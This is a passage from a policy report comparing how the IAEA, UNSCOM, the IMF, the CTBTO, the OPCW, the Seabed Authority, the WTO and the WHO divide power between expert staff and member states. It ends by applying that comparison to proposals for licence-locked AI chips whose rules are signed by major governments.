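UNSCOM had at least agreed to that operation. In March 1999, the *Washington Post* reported another that took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with its mandate. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The American technicians who installed the equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

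The American government admitted the radio operation and defended it, saying that UNSCOM had asked for the help, that UN resolutions called for it, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to guard its weapons and its president (Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). A White House spokesman refused to discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the hidden antennas. "Everything that the United States did was to support UNSCOM," he said, adding that nobody had used the intelligence to try to overthrow the Iraqi regime (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

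UN officials denied taking part. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, said in January 1999 that he had no evidence of spying, "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). Butler called the January reports "simply untrue" (The Irish Times, *Butler rejects 'spying' reports*). That summer he was less categorical. He told Scoblic, in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he had reduced the use of intelligence help in 1998 to protect UNSCOM's reputation. He also said people had credibly argued that someone had tried to "piggyback" on UNSCOM's equipment, but that he could not know what had happened without his knowledge. He did know that some of his staff had leaked assessments to their home governments, and said they were not Americans.

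A few technicians had apparently deceived the whole organisation for about three years, and Butler, its chairman, still could not say for sure whether they had.

The spying damaged UNSCOM's credibility, though none of these accounts suggests that it changed what UNSCOM reported about Iraq's weapons. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of being spies, and now it could point to American admissions. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL. A UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate whose staff worked for the UN.

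That reform reduced but did not remove the risk from divided loyalties. The IAEA, for example, still takes on "cost-free experts", specialists whose governments pay for them. Borrowed equipment is also a risk. The second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips would monitor the data passing in and out, so whoever supplied or maintained it would have the same opportunity as the technicians in Baghdad.

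### A Director General with a preference: Yukiya Amano

Amano, a Japanese diplomat, took over the IAEA in December 2009 with American support. *IAEA* (2009), a confidential cable sent that October by the US Mission in Vienna, describes American diplomats' talks with him. Amano told the ambassador that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which rightly expected him to be fair and independent, but that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every ...", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He had also asked the head of the safeguards department whether the reports on Iran and Syria needed to be written differently.

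WikiLeaks released the cable about fourteen months later. Amano refused to comment on it but denied any bias, saying, "I will continue to make my reports based on facts" (Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation*).

The cable is weaker evidence than it looks, because diplomats like to report that a new official is on their side. John Large, a nuclear consultant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*, suggested that Amano might have told the other major powers the same thing. Large also thought that outsiders watched inspections too closely for Amano to show any bias. That is true of measurements, but much less so of decisions about which secret documents to believe or how strongly to word a suspicion.

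Amano's reports are a better test of capture than his private remarks. Many people read his first report on Iran, in February 2010, as a harder line. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Judging the Mood at the IAEA*, found that it contained no evidence of Iranian weapons work that was not already public. His staff's 2011 judgement on Syria's reactor suited the United States, but later evidence supported it. His publication of the intelligence on Iran is harder to assess, because outsiders could not examine the originals.

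A Director General can therefore agree with one government and still report accurately. But once people believe an agency head is partial, Rauf says, that belief is hard to dispel. Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path* reports that many developing countries already saw Amano as a tool of the West when he was elected. Iran could then dismiss his findings without answering them.

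The United States had also learned that it could not always get the Director General it wanted. It campaigned unsuccessfully against a third term for ElBaradei, who had rejected its intelligence on Iraq. According to a leaked cable discussed in Arms Control Wonk's *The Case Against ElBaradei* (2011), John Carlson, who later argued for the strict reading of paragraph 19, wrote a paper to help that campaign. The Board chooses a Director General by a two-thirds majority, as Forethought notes, so if all 35 members vote, any 12 can block a candidate. This makes it hard for one camp to install its preferred candidate, but easier for a minority to keep out an independent one.

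### A Director General who wants another job: Rafael Grossi

In 2026 Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General while still reporting on Iran. Governments nominate the candidates, who must disclose how they finance their campaigns, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Security Council then recommends one of them to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a recommendation.

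The Council held its first secret straw poll on 30 July 2026, with seven candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica reportedly came first (Massoud, *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*, 2026). Six weeks later the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council. In the seventh poll, on 30 October, Grynspan had 11 positive votes and Grossi 9, according to Skai.gr's *Εκλογή ΓΓ ΟΗΕ* (2026). In the tenth, on 30 November, seven members encouraged Grossi's candidacy and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged it. Grynspan still led with 11 positive votes, but two permanent members discouraged her. In early December the Council had not chosen anyone, although António Guterres's term was due to end on 31 December (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

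Grossi had a clear conflict of interest, because all five governments that could veto his candidacy had taken sides in the dispute on which he was reporting. Three supported the referral, while Russia and China opposed it. But because he needed all five governments, he had more reason to be cautious than to favour either side.

The ballots suggest that neither camp fully supported Grossi. Three permanent members discouraged him, and Russia and China could be only two of them, so at least one was the United States, Britain or France. The votes are secret, and governments had many reasons besides Iran for how they voted.

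It is impossible to know whether the campaign changed Grossi's wording. His main finding in November, that inspectors had worked only at Bushehr, left little room for bias, since Iran itself said monitoring could not proceed. He had more discretion over emphasis, such as how to weigh Iran's refusals against the bombing. In March 2026 Rauf said the agency's standing had improved considerably under Grossi and that people again saw it as technically independent. His praise carries some weight because a Russian institute published the interview, but he gave it before the straw polls began.

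An agency could avoid such doubts by requiring a head who runs for another office to hand politically sensitive reports to a deputy. This would be imperfect, since the deputy might owe their job to the candidate.

### Bias in the numbers: the IMF

Amano and Grossi are single cases, and nobody can know what a different Director General would have written. Researchers can test for bias more rigorously when a staff makes hundreds of similar judgements that can later be checked against events. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, regularly publishes forecasts of growth and inflation.

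Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, studied forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. As elections approached, countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts. A low forecast helps a government before an election by making its economic policy look sound. The United States is the IMF's most powerful member and the only one that can block, on its own, decisions requiring 85 per cent of the votes, such as changes to members' quotas.

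Countries that owed the IMF a lot of money received lower inflation forecasts. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the IMF engages in "defensive forecasting", because a high forecast for a large borrower would imply that the IMF's own programme was failing. The staff may have been protecting their institution without pressure from any government.

These are correlations, and political scientists disagree about how much influence the United States has over the IMF. Many of the results depend on measuring a country's closeness to the United States by how often the two vote alike in the General Assembly, and the results can weaken under other measures. But the link with elections is hard to explain by economics alone. The study is also the clearest statistical sign that expert staff can produce biased findings, even when the findings are numbers that anyone can later check.

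### Independence on paper and in practice

The IAEA Statute forbids instructions from governments, but none of the channels described so far requires them. A government can lend a technician, withhold a photograph or support a sympathetic candidate without telling an inspector what to write.

Formal independence may be a poor guide to how well an organisation works. Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared more than fifty international organisations and concluded that independence in practice is associated with better performance, while independence on paper is not. On this account, governments that use organisations for narrow national ends do more harm than officials who pursue their own aims, the danger that delegation theory stresses. The relationship could run in both directions, since good performance may also earn an organisation more independence.

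Governments have blunter means of pressure too. The United States pays about 25 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget. Most of its professional staff must leave after about seven years and may look to governments for their next job. States can vote an agency's head out of office, and some have imposed sanctions on international officials.

### Permanent seats and voting blocs

Governments have a right to influence the IAEA's Board, so it is harder to tell when the Board has been captured. The test is whether its members apply the agency's rules or only protect their own interests and allies.

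Designated seats give some governments a lasting advantage. The states that hold them can expect to judge cases for decades, while elected members leave after two years, so designated members know the precedents and have time to build alliances. Many of them also sell nuclear technology, which gives them a commercial reason to be lenient with customers.

Elected members can have even more direct conflicts of interest. Libya voted against the verdict on North Korea in 1993, and in 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance. Syria voted against referring Iran in February 2006, while it was secretly building a reactor. Neither vote changed the result, but both governments had their own reasons to want weak enforcement.

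A minority bloc that always votes together can control a board. Suppose all 35 members vote, and those outside the bloc vote at random. A single member would be on the winning side about 57 per cent of the time, a bloc of five about 82 per cent, and a bloc of twelve 99.5 per cent. Real governments do not vote at random, so the figures only illustrate the advantage a bloc has when the other members are divided.

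The Board's recent votes show some signs of blocs. Russia and China opposed both the 2025 verdict on Iran and the 2026 referral, while the four Western sponsors supported them. Rauf says that in Board meetings Western states often dwell only on Iran's failures to cooperate, while Russia and China stress its cooperation and play down the failures. But governments may vote together because they agree, and the Board has held too few recorded votes on non-compliance to test this statistically. The blocs are not fixed, as the 2006 referral of Iran showed.

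### What a vote is worth

The evidence that governments pay for votes comes from the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used this turnover to compare American aid to developing countries before, during and after their terms, with data from 1946 to 2001.

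On average, when a country joined the UN Security Council, its aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent and its aid from the UN rose by 8 per cent. In times of crisis, the extra aid could reach $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN, according to GhanaWeb's *Vote buying in UN Security Council by any other form*.

Aid rose sharply in the year a country was elected to the Council and returned to its old level almost as soon as the term ended. Kuziemko and Werker considered two innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might win both a seat and more aid because it was becoming more active in world affairs. Neither fits the quick fall in aid, because a country keeps its needs and its diplomatic skill after it leaves the Council. The increase was also larger in years with a major international crisis, when a vote would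 be worth more. A country cannot easily choose to serve in such a year, so this is the strongest evidence that donors were paying for influence.

The study does not show that the aid changed any vote. Elected members' votes may not be worth buying, since a resolution needs nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members. By one standard measure of voting power, which counts how often a member casts the deciding vote, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent and each elected member less than 0.2 per cent. But a government may also want a large majority to make its policy look legitimate, as the United States did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Threats work too, and Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq. Later research found that members that voted against the United States received neither extra American aid nor extra loans from the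 IMF and the World Bank.

Most of the increase in UN aid came through UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. Elected members had no special access to UNICEF, so the most likely explanation is that the United States used its influence over UNICEF's staff to win votes in another organisation's council.

Money can also help a country win a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) shows that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected. Rich countries may therefore buy seats, while poor ones are paid after they are elected.

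A buyer might prefer an IAEA governor's vote to that of an elected Security Council member, because nobody on the Board has a veto and each member has one thirty-fifth (almost 3 per cent) of the formal voting power. But a Board verdict often has little effect without the Security Council's support, so the buyer would get less for the money.

### Which kind of capture is easier to see?

It seems that a staff could be captured in secret through a few people, while capturing a board would be visible and require many votes. The difference in numbers holds up fairly well. The table shows how many members would have had to switch their votes from for to against to defeat the Board's main resolutions on non-compliance.

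| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Switches needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | 13 |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 11 |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | 12 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | 6 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 8 |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 10 |

If a Security Council member's vote costs $45 million in a crisis, eight votes would cost $360 million. Capturing a secretariat may take only a few people, since a handful of technicians were enough to misuse UNSCOM's equipment and the cable about Amano concerned a single official.

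But preventing a vote is easier than winning one. Because the IAEA Board never voted on South Korea or Egypt, nobody can count how many governments were protecting a friend. The IMF's Executive Board also seldom holds formal votes. A board that works by consensus can hide its members' influence almost as well as a staff can.

A recorded vote does not reveal a government's motives either. Security Council members' votes were public, but it took a statistical study covering more than fifty years to show that countries received more aid while they held seats. UNSCOM's hidden antennas became public after about three years, and Amano's private assurances after fourteen months. In Grossi's candidacy, by contrast, the staff member's conflict of interest was public, but governments voted on him in secret.

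Outsiders can check a biased finding afterwards, because another laboratory can test the swab or a later government can open the site, as happened in Syria. A selective investigation is harder to catch because the cases it skips produce no finding to test. As long as "non-compliance" has no agreed definition, a board's decision to spare an ally is just as hard to test.

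## How do other international organisations divide the two roles?

The IAEA's Board can spare a state by never holding a vote, as it did with South Korea and Egypt, because a staff report has no consequences unless a majority acts. In some other organisations, an inspection or ruling goes ahead unless enough governments vote to stop it, so a government that wants to protect an ally needs many others to support it openly.

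The table compares six procedures, roughly in order of how much the experts can do without the states' consent. The experts are not always permanent staff. The International Seabed Authority relies on a commission of specialists whom governments nominate, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) on panellists who each serve for a single dispute.

| Body and procedure | Staff's or experts' role | States' role | Majority | If states do nothing |
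|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty organisation: on-site inspection | Run the sensors, check the request, inspect | One state requests, the Council approves | 30 of 51 in favour | No inspection |
| Chemical weapons organisation: challenge inspection | Check the request, inspect | One state requests, the Council may stop it | 31 of 41 against | The inspection goes ahead |
| Seabed Authority: exploration or mining plan | A commission recommends approval | The Council may reject the plan | Two-thirds against, with a majority in each of four chambers | The plan stands, normally after 60 days |
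| WTO: trade ruling | A panel decides the dispute | Members may reject the ruling | Consensus against | The ruling stands, unless a party appeals |
| World Health Organization: health emergency | The Director-General declares it | The affected state gives its view | No vote | The Director-General's decision stands |
| IAEA fuel bank: release of uranium | The Director General judges whether an applicant qualifies | The Board set the conditions in advance | No vote on each release | The Director General can release the fuel |

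### Nuclear tests: no inspection without thirty votes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022) bans all nuclear explosions. Under the treaty, a Technical Secretariat runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. These readings may not settle whether an explosion was nuclear, so the treaty also allows on-site inspections.

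Only a state can request an inspection. The Director-General passes the request to the accused government within six hours, and that government has 72 hours to explain the event. The Executive Council, which has 51 member states, must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If fewer than 30 members vote in favour, preparations stop and the request lapses. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can prevent an inspection without any of them openly opposing it.

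Thirty is halfway between a simple majority of the Council (26) and the two-thirds majority (34) it needs for most other matters of substance. China insisted on more than a simple majority during the negotiations.

Once inspectors are in the country, the default reverses. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and they carry on unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop them. Drilling still needs separate approval by 26 votes, as does extending the inspection beyond its normal 60 days, by up to 70 more. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, the Council needs 34 votes to overrule them. Allies of an accused state therefore have their best chance of blocking an inspection at the start, when 22 members can do so by withholding their votes, whereas a month later 26 would have to vote to stop it.

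The inspectors report facts, and the Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty. If the Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

The treaty comes closer than the IAEA Statute to a measurable test for privileged seats. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, which regions can judge by the number of monitoring stations a state hosts, its monitoring expertise and its budget contribution. One seat in each region rotates in alphabetical order among the states that have gone longest without one.

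None of these voting rules has ever been used, because the treaty enters into force only when all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, and nine ratifications are now missing, including those of the United States and China. The sensor network already works, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But no government could request an inspection of the test site, because the treaty was not in force.

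### Chemical weapons: thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the opposite default. Under Article IX, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection at once. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

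The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its 41 members (31) vote against it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The requesting state and the accused state cannot take part. If both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, so the Council cannot stop the inspection if any nine of them abstain or are absent.

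The staff have little discretion over what to inspect, because the Director-General's instructions to the team must conform to the request. Afterwards the roles divide much as they do at the IAEA. The inspectors report the facts and how well the state cooperated, and the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor has any state used the Convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions, including to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. The OPCW says this is because negotiators designed the formal procedures for a different political environment.

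The drawbacks of requesting an inspection of another state probably matter too. A government has to accuse the other state by name and may have to reveal secret information to justify itself. If the inspectors find nothing, it looks reckless, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. Inviting the OPCW to one's own territory has none of these drawbacks. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked OPCW staff to identify the poison, which they could do without inspecting anything in Russia.

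Challenge inspections can deter states even if they are never used, and nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments abandoned for fear of one. But the threat did not deter Syria, which joined the Convention in 2013. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that OPCW investigations found Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. No other member demanded a challenge inspection during that time, although the Council would very probably have let one go ahead.

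The 12-hour deadline also depends on arrangements that many governments have not made. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. Some 49 had either issued only short visas or given too little information about visas. A state without the 31 votes needed to block the inspection might still delay the inspectors at the airport.

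### Naming the attacker

For years the OPCW's staff could report that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. From 2015 a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators identified those responsible for attacks in Syria, under a mandate from the Security Council. In November 2017, after the team had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the mandate's renewal. The team ceased to exist when the mandate expired, so Russia could end its work without having to win an argument about the evidence.

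Other governments then moved the job to a body without a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's Conference, in which every member state has one vote, decided that the OPCW's own staff should identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds. The Conference also allowed the Director-General to help any member state investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the culprits. In its first report, published in April 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017.

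The Russian Mission to the UN calls the team illegitimate and says that Western countries pushed the decision through in violation of the Convention. The objection has some force. The Convention makes the Council responsible for dealing with non-compliance and forbids every use of chemical weapons, so a report that names a government as the user comes very close to finding that government in breach. Supporters' best answer is that identifying who dropped a bomb is a factual question, like identifying the chemical in it, and that governments still decide how to respond. The Conference, not the staff, suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15.

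The staff still cannot choose their own cases. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that under the Convention the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation". At the same session, Britain pressed for the staff to do more. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches since 2022, and that member states had urged the staff to identify who was responsible for attacks there under their existing mandates.

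### Seabed mining: the experts' advice sets the default

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. A company or state that wants to explore or mine an area submits a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission examines the plan and makes a recommendation. Its members are experts whom governments nominate and the Authority's 36-member Council elects.

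A 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets the effect of that recommendation. If the Commission favours the plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, including a majority in each of four groups of states, called chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If the Commission opposes the plan or makes no recommendation, the plan fails unless the Council approves it under its ordinary rules, which require two-thirds in favour.

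The chambers make a favourable recommendation very hard to overturn. Three of them have only four members each, representing large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and major exporters. A majority of four is three, so two members of one chamber can save a plan that the other 34 members of the Council want to reject. In the investors' chamber, those two could be states with mining interests. Negotiators wanted to reassure industrial countries that a majority of developing states would not block their companies, but the result also gives a few interested governments a great deal of protection.

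By 2025 the Authority had issued about thirty exploration contracts, and the Council had not overturned any of the Commission's favourable recommendations. The Council had approved no commercial mining, because members had not agreed on the rules for it. The 1994 agreement also sets a default for this case. A state can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years, and if the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, made this demand in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules, and governments disagreed about whether "consider" left them free to refuse.

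Defaults do not bind countries outside the organisation. Forethought notes that the United States stayed out of the Authority, which would not accept weighted voting. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of the company that Nauru sponsors, applied to the American government instead of the Authority for permission to mine.

### Trade rulings and the missing judges

The WTO shows the effect of a default rule more clearly than the other bodies do, because it changed the rule and kept much else the same. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute took effect only if members accepted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it alone.

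Under Article 16 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings since 1995 have taken effect unless members decide by consensus to reject them. That consensus would have to include the country that won the dispute, and members have never rejected a ruling this way. Under Article 22, if the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it unless members decide by consensus to refuse.

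The losing side in a WTO dispute can appeal, but the original rule, that one objection blocks a decision, still applied to the appointment of appeal judges. The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case, and governments appointed them by consensus. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, complaining that the judges had gone beyond their mandate and created obligations that governments had never accepted. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear cases.

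Under Article 16, members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing government could therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges, which in practice gave it back the veto it lost in 1995. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the agreement does not bind the United States.

The American tactic, which many governments regarded as sabotage, also reflected a weakness in the design, because governments had no practical way to correct the judges. They could adopt an official interpretation of the trade agreements, but this takes three-quarters of the members, according to Forethought's summary of the voting rules. A default that makes experts' rulings almost impossible to overturn gives a dissatisfied government a reason to attack the experts' appointments instead.

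### Health emergencies: one person decides

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General decides whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency, without a vote by any group of states. This power comes from Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The Director-General must consult the country where the outbreak began and ask a committee of outside experts for advice, but neither can veto the decision. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members of the committee opposed it and only six supported it.

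The declaration compels nobody to act. The Director-General can issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade, but these are non-binding under the Regulations and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice. States seem to have accepted a powerful Director-General partly because they kept full control of their own responses.

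Giving the decision to one person does not guarantee speed. Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials had worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies. Under WHO rules, an emergency begins only when the Director-General declares it, so governments that want a delay need to persuade only one person.

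### The IAEA's uranium reserve

The IAEA itself runs a procedure in which the staff take the final decision. Most nuclear power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. A country that fears losing its foreign supply has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could later make material for weapons. To reduce that incentive, the IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. A country that loses its supply and cannot replace it may buy from this reserve, which the IAEA calls a mechanism of last resort.

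The Board created the reserve, known as the fuel bank, on 3 December 2010. The vote was 28 to 0 with six abstentions and one member absent, according to Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The Board fixed the conditions for releasing fuel at the same time. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists five that the Director General must confirm:

- A power reactor's fuel supply has broken down.
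- The country cannot obtain fuel on the market, from another government or by other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and complies with it.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report concluded that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning the country.

The buyer also pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Director General must report to the Board on the procedure. The Board had accepted this approach a year earlier for a similar reserve at Angarsk in Russia. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the Board did not need to authorise each Angarsk supply agreement, but that the Director General should keep it informed. The Board performs only the first of the five acts in the laboratory's licence application, which run from setting the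 rule to carrying out a decision.

Some of the conditions require more judgement than others. Records show whether a safeguards agreement is in force, but it is harder to tell whether a country "cannot" obtain fuel. If a supplier cancels a contract and the only other seller asks three times the usual price, a strict Director General could say that fuel is available, while a generous one could treat the price as a refusal. The Director General also relies partly on the annual safeguards conclusion, which is itself a judgement by the organisation's own staff.

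Under the fifth condition, a country does not qualify while a safeguards issue about it is before the Board, even if the Board has not found any breach. Governments that wanted to keep a rival from getting fuel might only need to keep its case open, without winning a vote. A country under long and inconclusive discussion, as Syria was for years, would be shut out the whole time. The condition makes sense as a safeguard against helping a cheating country build weapons, but because the Board has no deadlines, it also allows political delay in a procedure designed to avoid it.

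Critics also wanted the conditions to cover more. Goldschmidt (2009), commenting on earlier drafts, found it remarkable that eligibility did not depend on nuclear safety or security. The later model contract requires the buyer to follow the IAEA's safety standards and protect the material adequately, but these are duties for a country that receives fuel, not conditions of eligibility.

### Who could still stop a delivery

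A government that sells uranium normally keeps the right to approve later transfers. Rauf (2015) recounts that some supplier states wanted the IAEA to get their consent before passing on uranium from the bank. The Secretariat refused, because a country that had lost its supply for political reasons could hardly rely on a reserve that the same suppliers could block. Rauf urged states that sold uranium to the bank not to insist on consent.

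The body that decides on a release does not always hold the material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the IAEA's Director General, not the Russian authorities, decides whether to release uranium stored at Angarsk. But Russia holds the uranium, and the Director General must ask it to deliver. In Kazakhstan the IAEA owns the uranium and controls the store, which it rents for one euro a year. Staff of the Ulba plant need the agency's permission to enter, except in an emergency. The Director General therefore depends less on the host's cooperation there, though Kazakhstan still guards the site.

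Transport still depends on governments. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the nearest suitable one, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail through Russia. In 2015 Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, signed an agreement with the IAEA promising to let the agency's cargo through without interference. The buyer takes ownership at the plant and must arrange the onward journey. If Russia stopped a train, the Director General's power to approve sales would not get it moving again.

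Rauf's account also gives a reason for boards to supervise their secretariats. The Board had promised to direct the project's governance and asked for a detailed financial plan. In Rauf's view, the Secretariat did not supply one, citing confidential procurement, and neither the Board nor the donors insisted. Negotiations with Kazakhstan took almost three and a half years, which he attributes partly to the Secretariat's inexperience. The bank began operating in October 2019, nearly nine years after the Board approved it.

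Nobody appears to have used the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the operator of the Ulba plant as saying that there had been no request for the fuel since 2019, and no later public report records one. The Secretariat had expected this and described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". Commercial suppliers deliver more than 380 reactor reloads a year, and the bank holds about three. The bank may have reassured countries that would otherwise have built enrichment plants, but its rules do not oblige buyers to give up enrichment, and it is hard to tell which countries it has influenced. With no known request, the Director General's judgement under the five conditions remains untested, including in the hard case where a powerful state has caused the shortage.

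Conditions fixed in advance also limit what the staff can do in a new situation. After the 2025 war, some suggested sending Iran's highly enriched uranium to Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia points out that the fuel bank's legal rules cover only low-enriched reactor fuel, so governments would have to negotiate new documents first. This protects states from a Director General who stretches the mandate, but it also means the staff cannot act quickly when something happens that the Board did not foresee.

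### What the default rule changes

A government's abstention has a different effect in each organisation because their default rules differ. At the test-ban organisation it would count against an inspection, at the OPCW it counts in favour, and at the IAEA it normally does not count.

If the IAEA Board had needed the test-ban treaty's proportion of 30 in 51, a resolution would have required 21 votes from its 35 members. The findings against Syria in 2011, with 17 votes, and Iran in June 2025, with 19, would have failed. If a finding had instead stood unless three-quarters of the Board rejected it, as with a challenge inspection, 27 members would have had to vote against it. No more than six did in any of the six main votes on non-compliance. The comparison is rough, because governments choose how to vote with the rules in mind, and some that abstained might have taken a side if abstaining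 had decided the outcome.

A default in favour of action does not help if nobody starts the procedure. The challenge inspection has one of the strongest defaults of these procedures, but no state has requested one in more than 25 years, while WTO members have brought over 600 disputes. A government that wins a trade dispute gains a market for its own exporters, whereas one that exposes a chemical weapons programme takes most of the diplomatic risk and shares the benefit with all the other members. The right to start a case therefore matters as much as the vote that follows, and among these bodies only the WHO gives that right to its staff.

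The choice of default also reflects which mistake the negotiators feared more. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention worried more about missing a hidden weapon than about making an unnecessary visit, while those who negotiated the test-ban treaty gave more weight to governments that feared having foreigners near their military sites. If AI chips need licences that expire, the default works against the laboratory, which must get the licences renewed to keep using the chips.

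An organisation can let its main decisions take effect without states' approval but require approval for the steps those decisions depend on. WTO rulings took effect automatically, but appointing a judge needed every member's agreement, and the United States used that requirement to disable appeals. The UN's investigators in Syria could name a culprit without a vote, but could not continue without a new mandate. If outgoing WTO judges had stayed in office until members agreed on their successors, an American objection would have lengthened a judge's term instead of emptying the court. But a government could then have kept a judge it liked in office by refusing every replacement.

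## Who holds the keys in existing proposals for controlling AI compute?

Any proposal for chips built to stop working when their licence expires must specify who can renew the licence and who can change its terms. The most detailed proposals give both powers to governments, usually the few that could make the scheme fail by not joining. They differ on how many governments must agree, what happens when they don't, and how far the technical staff can act alone.

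### Rules that every major power must sign

In *Part III* of the series that proposed sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival states could share control of the chips. The states would agree on a small set of approvers, probably major powers or blocs, and the factory would load the approvers' public keys into every device. The chips would accept a new ruleset only if all the approvers had signed it.

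Each ruleset would expire after, say, three months, to force owners to install the latest one. With expiry alone, any approver could stop every chip by refusing to sign the next ruleset. Aarne and Petrie therefore add an easier procedure that lets a majority of approvers extend the current rules.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan, and all but India want to lower the licensing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. India alone could block the change. The old threshold would then stay in force as long as three of the five signed extensions, and the chips would lock only if three refused.

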